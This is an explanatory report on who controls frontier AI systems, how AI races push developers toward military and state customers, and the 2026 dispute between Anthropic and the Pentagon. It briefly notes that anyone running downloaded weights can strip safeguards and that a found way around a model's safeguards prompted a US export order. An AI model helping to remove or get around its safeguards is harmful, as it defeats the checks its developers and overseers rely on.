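# AI Races, Military and State Customers, and Control of Frontier Systems

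## What does it mean to control a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, judges a frontier model against the most advanced models of its own day, so the threshold rises as models improve. A small number of private companies, the developers, build these systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the best known in the United States, and Moonshot and Alibaba are among those in China. The same model that writes software for a bank can look for weaknesses in a foreign network, so armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies also want frontier systems.

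"Control" is harder to define because it can mean several different powers. One party may own a model, another may keep the only working copy, and a third may be able to have it switched off. Talk of a government "taking over AI" could refer to any of these powers, and a government could have one without the others.

### The parts of a frontier system

Control of a frontier AI system centres on its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of connected units, and that each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it gets what the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars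 to produce.

Moonshot recommends using 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, to serve Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from this that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient to run such a model.

Running a model also takes serving software, which spreads the model over the chips and handles users' requests. Developers then add an interface, tools such as web search, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with this software. The difference matters for control because some safeguards are in the added software, and anyone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave those safeguards out.

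Building the next model takes far more resources than running the current one. The first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors at three to five billion dollars, and its power demand at 130 to 180 megawatts. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development cost, and much of what they know exists nowhere else. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a thief who steals a weight file gets a capability they can use at once, while one who steals know-how can build frontier models if they also have the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

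"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cut the requirement to an eighth. A ministry that obtained a developer's weights but not its staff would have a useful system, but rivals could match it with less computing every month.

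### Seven rights, four parties

Control of a frontier AI system divides into at least seven rights, which different parties can hold. In a hypothetical case, the defence ministry of a European country uses a large model to translate and sort intercepted messages. An American developer trained the model, and an American cloud company serves it from a data centre near the ministry. The fourth party is the US government, which has not bought anything or signed any agreement.

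| Control right | What its holder can do | Who holds it here |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Sell or license the model as property | The developer |
| Custody of the weights | Keep a working copy and decide who gets near it | The cloud company for the copy in use, the developer for the original |
| Modification | Retrain the model, or remove its safeguards | The developer |
| Release | Decide who may use the model, and whether anyone may download it | The developer, within US export rules |
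| Setting terms of use | Forbid some uses and require checks on the rest | The developer and the cloud company |
| Priority access | Go first when computing capacity is short | The ministry, if it has paid for reserved capacity |
| Shutdown | Stop the model from running | The developer or the cloud company, and the US government by legal order |

In practice, one company can own a model while another has custody of the working copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs or customers' requests.

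Control over terms of use can be divided among the developer, the cloud provider and the customer. AWS's *Data retention* rules list three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic requires human review of use as a condition of access. AWS carries out that review, keeping requests and answers for up to 30 days without passing them to Anthropic. Customers must opt in to use the models, unless they qualify for an exemption that AWS assesses together with Anthropic. AWS may also run automated checks for breaches of its own terms and those of developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page. A ministry without an exemption must therefore decide whether to use the models if AWS may review its intercepts.

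The US government's place in the table is also based on a real event. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it turned both models off for everyone, including customers who used them through cloud platforms, at the same time. Foreign access to Fable, the more widely used of the two, returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who regarded this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights.

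Any party that can shut down a frontier AI system can do so alone, so keeping the system running requires the consent of every such party. A state's own ability to shut the system down therefore doesn't guarantee it access. To have assured access, the state must ensure that nobody else can shut the system down, or have a substitute ready in case someone does.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights once outsiders have them. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Publishing the weights therefore gives custody of the model, and the practical power to modify it, to everyone with enough hardware, including foreign states.

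Holding a right on paper is also different from being able to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. It separates technical control, where someone can monitor or stop the system, from institutional control, where someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. The invented ministry could negotiate a contract that promises a month's notice before any shutdown, but if the supplier shut the system down without notice, the ministry would have only a legal complaint unless it had a second model on its own machines.

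Papers disagree about which of the seven rights matters most to a state. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) emphasises custody, on the grounds that a conflict with the supplier over terms does not arise when the government controls the weights. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that owning every model matters less than owning the system around the models, meaning the layers that set policy, authorise actions and keep the logs. A state that owns those layers can replace one supplier's model with another's. Both papers seem right about different dangers, though neither approach guarantees access to future models. Custody protects a state against a supplier that changes its mind about a model already delivered. Replaceability protects it against dependence on any single company, but helps little if every good supplier insists on the same restriction.

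### Customer, regulator, owner

A state can be a developer's customer, regulator or owner. As a customer, it gets what its contract provides, and its main threat is to buy elsewhere. As a regulator, it binds companies by law whether or not it buys anything from them. As an owner, it votes its shares, appoints directors and can choose the chief executive.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines control of a company in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) as decisive influence over it, usually through a majority of votes or the power to appoint the board. In exceptional cases, a contract alone can confer that influence. Genuine regulation normally does not count as control, however strongly it affects the company. The OECD also recommends that governments keep their role as owner clearly separate from their role as market regulator.

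These definitions concern control of a company, so they don't cover everything that matters in controlling a model. A government could hold a copy of a developer's weights on a classified network without owning any shares in the company. It could also buy a majority of the shares and then lose the researchers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum, and examines custody, release authority, access and final decision rights. "Soft nationalization" is the common name for gradual movement along that continuum without a takeover.

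One government can also hold two of these positions at once. The US Defense Department buys models while the Commerce Department regulates their export. A state that doesn't get what it wants as a customer may be tempted to use its powers as a regulator. That possibility became real in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two military uses that the company refused to allow.

### Dual-use technology and capability races

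A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Satellite navigation guides delivery vans and missiles, and encryption protects bank payments and military orders. Governments have long tried to control trade in such goods, with uneven success. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the US government had largely removed the controls. It kept the power to deny its satellite navigation signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China responded by building or reviving their own systems.

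Once a frontier model's weights are published, they can be copied as easily as encryption software. But if users can reach a model only through its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw access, much as a satellite operator can withdraw its signal.

In a capability race, each side speeds up for fear that a rival will reach a more capable system first. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a trap in which each company can slow only its own work. A company that pauses while the rest continue may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. As a result, all of them can end up moving faster than any of them thinks wise. The same reasoning applies to states.

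Because fear drives AI races, the belief that others are racing can be enough to start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing the United States now, it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

Races between companies and races between states should be analyzed separately. Competition with Anthropic would give OpenAI reason to hurry even if no foreign power existed, but it is much less obvious that the Pentagon would care which company was ahead.

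### The claim and how it could fail

People often assert that competition over AI will deliver the technology into the hands of the state. Put so broadly, the claim is nearly impossible to test. It becomes testable as a chain of three links:

1. Capability races make ties to the state more valuable to developers.
2. Capability races make states want assured access to frontier systems.
3. The resulting ties move control rights from developers to the state.

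Each link can hold or fail without the others, but the chain holds only if all of them do. If each of the three links had a 75 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain would have about a 42 per cent chance of holding.

Contract money is unlikely to be the developers' only motive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US defence awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, so an award paid out in full would equal about 0.3 per cent of that. If races raise the value of state ties, that value probably comes from things only a government can provide or make easier to get. The Cairo Review names chips, power, permits and access to foreign markets along with procurement.

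The case for a link between competition and state business would be weaker if developers under heavy pressure from rivals sought no more of that business than those under little pressure, or if a company could refuse it and keep its position. The case would be weaker still if sales to ministries simply grew in step with sales to banks and hospitals, since ordinary commerce would then explain the pattern without the race.

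The Cairo Review predicts that once frontier models become central to military work, governments will demand assured access and the power to override the supplier. If governments kept buying under suppliers' ordinary terms, including usage limits, that would count against the prediction. So would an equally strong demand for control in countries that face no serious rival, because something other than a race would then be causing it.

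Besides rivalry, the most obvious reason a state might seek control of a frontier system is fear of misuse. Reports traced the Commerce Department's June order to the discovery of a way around a model's safeguards, which would have alarmed officials even without a Chinese competitor. A state can also seek assured access without taking anything from a developer. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same month, directs US national security agencies to obtain commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to preserve operational control of their mission systems.

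The third link needs the most evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a future in which the government buys highly strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it. If states came to depend on frontier systems while developers kept custody of them and the power to modify them and set terms, the link would fail, however large the contracts grew. Dependence could even give developers more bargaining power.

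Two other patterns could be mistaken for support. Control rights might pass to the state through regulation that would have applied anyway. The June order, for example, bound Anthropic as an exporter and could have bound a developer with no government customers. Rights might also pass from the developer to a cloud company. A fair test therefore requires recording who held each of the seven rights before and after the state became a customer, and checking whether the customer relationship caused the change. A developer that drops one usage restriction to win a contract gives up some control, but far less than one that hands over its weights with permission to retrain them.

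## Why would a race push a developer toward state customers?

Selling to a defence ministry can bring a developer money, help with chips and permits, and influence over how officials use and regulate AI. A developer that refuses can lose much more than the value of the sale. Competition makes most of these considerations more important, though it also gives developers some reasons to avoid state customers.

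### Defence revenue and the computing bill

Racing is expensive, which gives a developer a strong reason to seek large customers, including states. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year deals. It had also committed to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth in one quarter.

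Defence ministries are not yet large customers. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Spread evenly, the full sum comes to $25 million a quarter, or 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It was a larger share when Anthropic signed the agreement, at 1.8 per cent of the $1.4 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic also had other government business. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a second-hand summary of the company's claims in court, puts its original 2026 forecast for recurring public-sector revenue at more than $500 million, which is still under 1 per cent of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

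The losses from exclusion could be much larger. Anthropic told the court that a full ban on business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Two billion dollars would be twenty times what the contract could pay in a year. Anthropic was suing for relief, so it had an incentive to give a high estimate. A federal appeals court described the risk as "relatively contained" when it refused to suspend one of the Pentagon's measures in April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic itself assured customers that the measure covered only their use of its Claude models in Pentagon contracts. But customers can leave out of fear even when the law lets them stay, so the measure may still lose Anthropic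 business that it doesn't legally restrict.

Access and the fear of exclusion probably matter more than sales to a company of Anthropic's size, but a small developer with few commercial customers might well put sales first.

### Chips, permits and protection

A government can speed up or delay a data centre. Its help with chips, power and permits is more valuable in a race, because a developer whose new cluster opens a year late may be a model generation behind.

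It is less clear that a developer has to sell to the military to get the government's help. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump backed more data centres in September 2026 after meeting technology executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was there, although his company was still in court with the Pentagon. General support for building data centres helps developers whether or not they supply the military. Officials have more leverage over a developer when they decide case by case, as with export licences.

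State customers can also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers. In February 2026, the Pentagon announced that defence contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon's cloud arm, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* identifies as Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner, is a Pentagon supplier, as is the chipmaker NVIDIA. If contractors had complied fully, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing it needed to stay in the race.

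States can also offer protection from theft and sabotage. A developer's lead is worth more to a thief in a close race, and intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies cannot easily learn. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how developers could work with the government to secure their models and secrets, and suggests studying industries where the state gives companies security assistance or where companies handle classified information. The need for protection is a good reason for a developer to cooperate with a security agency, but a weaker reason to sell it a model. Strict security also slows research, so a developer in a hurry may put it off.

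### A voice in the rules

Supplying the state gives a developer a chance to put its views to officials. OpenAI says in its account of its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon that it will join a planned working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. A seat in such a group is valuable in a race, because a rule that delays one company by three months and its rivals by none could decide who leads.

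Developers can benefit from government policy without selling to the military. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House's September accord with the industry as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Those terms benefit companies whether or not the Pentagon favours them. Supplying the military may also limit a developer's freedom to speak. In an internal memo, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company supported AI regulation. If he was right, a developer might have to campaign less for regulation to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

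### Careless rivals and foreign ones

A developer may also accept military work because it expects someone worse to take it otherwise. OpenAI presented its terms partly as a service to the industry, hoping that they would "help create a pathway for other labs". The fear that someone worse will take the work is stronger in a race, since more companies can do it and those behind have more reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often, and that participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The experiment was a simplified game, so it is only weak evidence about how a company's board would behave.

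The argument is much weaker when the customer demands unrestricted use. A careful developer that signs gives up the contract terms it meant to rely on to limit how the model is used. It can still train the model to behave well and advise the people using it, but it may not see what they do. According to the district court, Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the department used Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so he would evidently rather have lost the work to a less restrictive rival than done it on the Pentagon's terms.

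The belief that democracies must keep a lead in AI is different because it concerns states. It gives a developer a reason to arm its own government even if the contract loses money, and that reason gets stronger as a foreign rival catches up. The Cairo Review finds this belief in Anthropic's public case and criticises that case for merging the need for safety governance with the need for a decisive American advantage over China.

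Yet the belief doesn't settle what a developer should agree to. Anthropic refused two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei defended these exceptions as cases in which AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". He saw concern for democracy as a reason both to work with the military and to refuse part of what it wanted.

This pressure can also reinforce itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on Chinese military analysts who, in interpreting the Go-playing program AlphaGo, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. When developers move closer to the Pentagon, they make that reading more plausible and give China more reason to speed up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it provokes such reactions.

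### A game with two developers

Several of these pressures depend on what a rival will do, as a small invented game illustrates. A ministry offers a contract worth v to two developers and asks each to accept unrestricted use. If both accept, they split the contract. If both refuse, they still split it, but on restricted terms, because the ministry has no other supplier. If only one accepts, it gets the whole contract.

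A developer that accepts suffers a loss, c, from departing staff, a damaged reputation and compromised principles. A developer that refuses alone suffers a penalty, p, such as exclusion from other government work. In the table, v is 4 and p is 3, which are illustrative values rather than estimates.

| What the developers do | Payoffs when c = 1 | Payoffs when c = 3 | Payoffs when c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
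| Both accept | 1 each | −1 each | −4 each |
| Only one accepts | 3 for the acceptor, −3 for the refuser | 1 for the acceptor, −3 for the refuser | −2 for the acceptor, −3 for the refuser |
| Both refuse | 2 each | 2 each | 2 each |

When c is 1, each developer does better by accepting, whether or not the other does. Both therefore accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

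When c is 3, there are two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices where neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice. If each expects the other to refuse, both refuse and get 2. If each expects the other to accept, both accept and lose 1, because a developer that refused alone would lose 3. Once c is above 5, refusing is better whatever the rival does.

A developer that puts the chance of its rival accepting at q does better to accept whenever

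v/2 + q × p > c.

A developer that accepts the contract gains half its value, v/2, in sales. It also avoids an expected penalty of q × p, where q is the chance that its rival accepts and p is the penalty for being the only one to decline. When c and p are both 3, the developer accepts if it thinks q is more than one in three. If p doubles to 6, anything above one in six is enough.

Rough figures from Anthropic's case show how little the money matters. Suppose a contract is worth $200 million, the penalty is $2 billion, and the developer values its own cost of accepting at $500 million. Accepting would gain it only $100 million in sales, so it would never accept for the money alone. But it would accept if it thought its rival had more than a 20 per cent chance of accepting.

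A race can raise p in several ways. Customers who leave an excluded developer can switch to good substitutes, and their payments then help a rival build its next model. A developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing is less able to absorb a year of weak revenue. Investors may also be scared off. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was heading for a public offering at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion while the government was willing to "switch off its flagship product overnight". Returning to government work can also take a long time, since Anthropic's original clearance for classified work took 18 months of vetting.

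The leader of a race may face a smaller penalty than the rest, however, because a state that excludes it loses the best model. The threat of exclusion is most credible against a developer that the state could replace immediately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted insiders who thought Anthropic's AI was far better for warfare than any competitor's, and that rivals might need months to come close. The same insiders put Anthropic's potential losses at tens of billions of dollars over the coming years, so they thought a break would harm both sides.

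Anthropic refused while rivals accepted, which makes sense in the game only if c is greater than v/2 + p. The company may have judged c to be that high, since it told the court that dropping its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected judges to reduce the penalty. Refusal also brought some reward that the game leaves out. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI took the Pentagon deal.

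### When the buyer has a third supplier

The game assumes that the ministry has no other supplier if both developers refuse. Suppose instead that a third company would then take the whole contract, so that both developers get 0 by refusing. When c is 3, each developer now does better by accepting, whatever the other does. Both accept and lose 1, and the good equilibrium, in which both refuse, no longer exists. If the state also penalises both developers when they both refuse, accepting is the better choice for every c below 5.

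The Pentagon has worked to put itself in this stronger position. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he "had many other vendors to choose from". The Pentagon later announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated aim was to "prevent AI vendor lock", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). This is close to the recommendation in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that states keep their AI suppliers replaceable.

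The eight suppliers are not equally good substitutes, because NVIDIA mainly sells chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly sell computing. That leaves considerably fewer than eight independent frontier developers on the list. Models with published weights are another source of supply, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* claims that open models already matched commercial ones for most tasks in early 2026. The insiders who spoke to Axios that same month thought the gap for warfare was still large. The government's conduct fits their view better, since by August it was discussing work with Anthropic on the new Mythos model in several sensitive areas, even as it defended its penalties in court.

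So the assumption that there is no third supplier is false for ordinary military work, but it may be partly true for the most advanced capabilities. A developer can refuse more safely when nobody else can match its model, but in a close race that advantage may last only months.

### What formal race models leave out

The best-known formal model of an AI race is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the precipice" (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it with competitors who each have a capability, c (unrelated to the cost in the game above), and choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest score, c − s, wins. Higher safety makes disaster less likely but slows the developer down.

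If a competitor with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.7, it scores 0.1. A weaker competitor with a capability of 0.6 can choose a safety level of 0.4, score 0.2 and win. The stronger one can respond by cutting its own safety, which gives the weaker one reason to cut further. If a disaster happens, every competitor gets zero.

This model has no customers, so it implies nothing directly about state customers. One way to add them is to suppose that a government's help with chips or power slightly increases a developer's capability. That increase would matter most when the scores are close, and would change nothing for a competitor that is far ahead or too far behind to catch up. This extension predicts that closely matched developers would concede the most to win a state's favour. The experiment on falling behind suggests a somewhat different prediction, that developers who are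 behind would make concessions first.

More recent models also do not answer this question. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms each choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (a full race) while a safety threshold rises steadily. When the firms are equally capable, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above the threshold, in which case both race. Self-interested rivals can therefore sometimes hold back together without being forced to. Joint refusal in the game with c at 3 works in a similar way, but the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* fear a shared disaster, while two developers facing a military contract may disagree about whether there is any danger at all.

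*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states that choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Their choices depend on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about the technology. Neither of these models includes a state that buys from a firm and can punish it for refusing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies its model to the White House accord. It separates three sources of excessive speed: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest between firms. A government contract that only the most willing supplier can win would intensify the contest. The effect on speed could be small if the prize is $200 million and much larger if it includes power and chips.

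A useful next model would combine the two levels. Each state would choose how hard to press its developers, knowing that the other state is watching, and each developer would choose whether to accept. The penalty p would then depend on the race between states, while how much it harmed a developer would depend on the race between companies.

### Reasons to stay away

Racing also raises c, the cost of accepting. Frontier research depends on a small number of people whom rivals are eager to hire, so a developer that offends its staff can lose them quickly. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI project, is the familiar precedent. One company's refusal can also raise c for the others, an effect missing from the simple game, where c is fixed. *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (Axios, 2026) reports that defence officials believed Amodei's public refusal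 was partly a signal to engineers at rival companies, and feared it could spoil the Pentagon's future dealings with the industry. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, did file a brief supporting Anthropic.

Developers also risk losing foreign customers. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's leverage over American developers makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to buyers who fear a sudden cut-off. A race makes these alternatives better and easier to find. A developer that sells widely abroad could easily lose more than the defence contract is worth, but those losses would build up slowly, whereas its own government could start excluding it within a day.

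Slow procurement used to be enough to keep many companies out of defense work. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites the finding of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, that the Pentagon was too slow and bureaucratic, and lacked the foundations to use AI even if it had it. For many start-ups, it made no economic sense to try to work with the Pentagon. Delay is a bigger problem in a race, because methods improve so quickly that a developer that spends 18 months in vetting may be selling an outdated model by the time it has permission. But the same delay gives companies that already have clearance a reason to stay.

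Developers that would all prefer to refuse could try to move from the bad equilibrium to the good one by agreeing to do so, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell can be such an agreement even when the buyer is a government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had acted illegally by jointly refusing court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees, although better pay might have improved the defence of poor clients. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding would endanger the public.

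Developers could reply that they were objecting to a use of their models, not seeking a higher price. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants, partly because its aims were political. But those boycotters were customers, while the developers would be competitors agreeing on the terms of their own sales, so the case gives them only limited support.

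Each developer may still refuse on its own and say so publicly. If other developers then come to expect refusal, q falls and joint refusal becomes easier without any agreement. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. To use that defence for a joint refusal of the Pentagon's terms, they would need approval from the government that wants those terms.

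## How far have developers moved toward military work?

The best-known case of an AI developer unilaterally refusing military work is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. The Pentagon had started Maven in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied software and engineering help. When staff learned of the contract, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel it and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told employees that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

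Google gave up little money by leaving, since its managers valued the contract at $9 million. The Pentagon also lost little, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, took on much of the work. In 2024 Palantir won a contract of up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting software that grew out of the project. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, military leaders credit Maven with greatly reducing the time it takes to identify and strike targets.

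Amazon and Microsoft responded to the 2018 protests by saying they would keep selling to the military. Google was pursuing large defence contracts again by 2021, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Google had bid for that work before ChatGPT came out and set off the current AI race.

### How the bans ended

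According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI used to forbid "military and warfare" uses of its models. It removed those words in January 2024, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the old wording made it unclear whether such projects were allowed. Eleven months later it took on work much closer to combat than cybersecurity, agreeing to help Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, with systems that detect and stop hostile drones.

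In June 2024 Anthropic began making exceptions to its usage rules to let selected government agencies analyse foreign intelligence with its Claude models, while keeping its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance. On 7 November 2024 it announced that Claude would be available inside Palantir's software for defence and intelligence agencies, and that AWS would host the model on a network approved for secret information. Through these established contractors, Anthropic could reach users who handle classified information without first building its own secure network.

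Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so its ban on military use depended on people choosing to obey it. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Three days later Meta allowed American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, to use Llama. It argued that American open models, rather than Chinese ones, should become the world's standard. The change freed American contractors from a licence restriction that they had to respect but that had evidently not stopped the Chinese researchers.

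In February 2025, Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications, which had included weapons. In *Responsible AI*, the post explaining the change, the company cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead in AI. Google replaced the list with a promise to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights.

Most of these policy changes came before the military was spending much on language models. Fortune (2024) counted roughly $670 million in Defense Department AI contracts over the two years after ChatGPT's release, spread over nearly 323 companies, or about $2 million each. The totals were only 20 per cent higher than in 2021 and 2022. A later Fortune (2024) article described much of the military's generative AI work in November 2024 as small projects and tests.

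### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined maximum of $800 million was more than the total Fortune had counted for two years of AI contracts, though the Pentagon may pay less. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision, for many kinds of mission. The office called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would adapt products companies already sold instead of commissioning its own.

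The office was also supplying language models through an Army system to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Other general-purpose models reached users inside existing military software, including the Maven Smart System. This was the successor to Maven, where Google's staff had protested the use of object recognition seven years earlier.

Much more detail comes from over 400 pages of contracts and amendments that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, although government officials blacked out large parts of them. The companies agreed to build prototypes for use throughout the military, to give it an advantage or help it make better decisions. The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

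The contracts bought people's time and knowledge as well as software. All four companies agreed to provide their best language models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how well their models performed and what later models might do. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. Engineers and policy experts from each company would join officials in tabletop exercises, where players talk through an invented crisis. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on using the technology responsibly.

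This exchange was supposed to change the models. The contracts describe "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A company that learns where its model fails on a military mission can train the next version to do better, while a rival without that access has to guess where its own model would fail. This information could be worth more to a developer than the fee, though how much information the companies received is not public.

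The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts tended to stress risks that served them, including a supposed AI arms race. If the Pentagon's picture of the race comes partly from companies that sell to it, their sales effort influences its demand for frontier systems. The Pentagon does need advice from developers, since few outsiders know their unreleased models well, but it could check that advice against independent tests.

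The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), which concerns a disputed draft clause on how often models refuse requests, reports that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its contract on 6 February 2026. Under an amendment dated 27 February, which covered classified networks, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its models. These engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and the commands for particular theatres of war.

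Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon to build systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The published passages support her claim of close cooperation better than her claim about what the systems are for. They mention warfighting and autonomous systems, but officials blacked out the descriptions of later deliverables, so readers cannot tell which tools would help select targets. The Intercept also notes that OpenAI's February amendment has a fully blacked-out section on "System Oversight", while the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. This difference proves little, because the government had not yet released the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

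The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### Who serves the classified networks now

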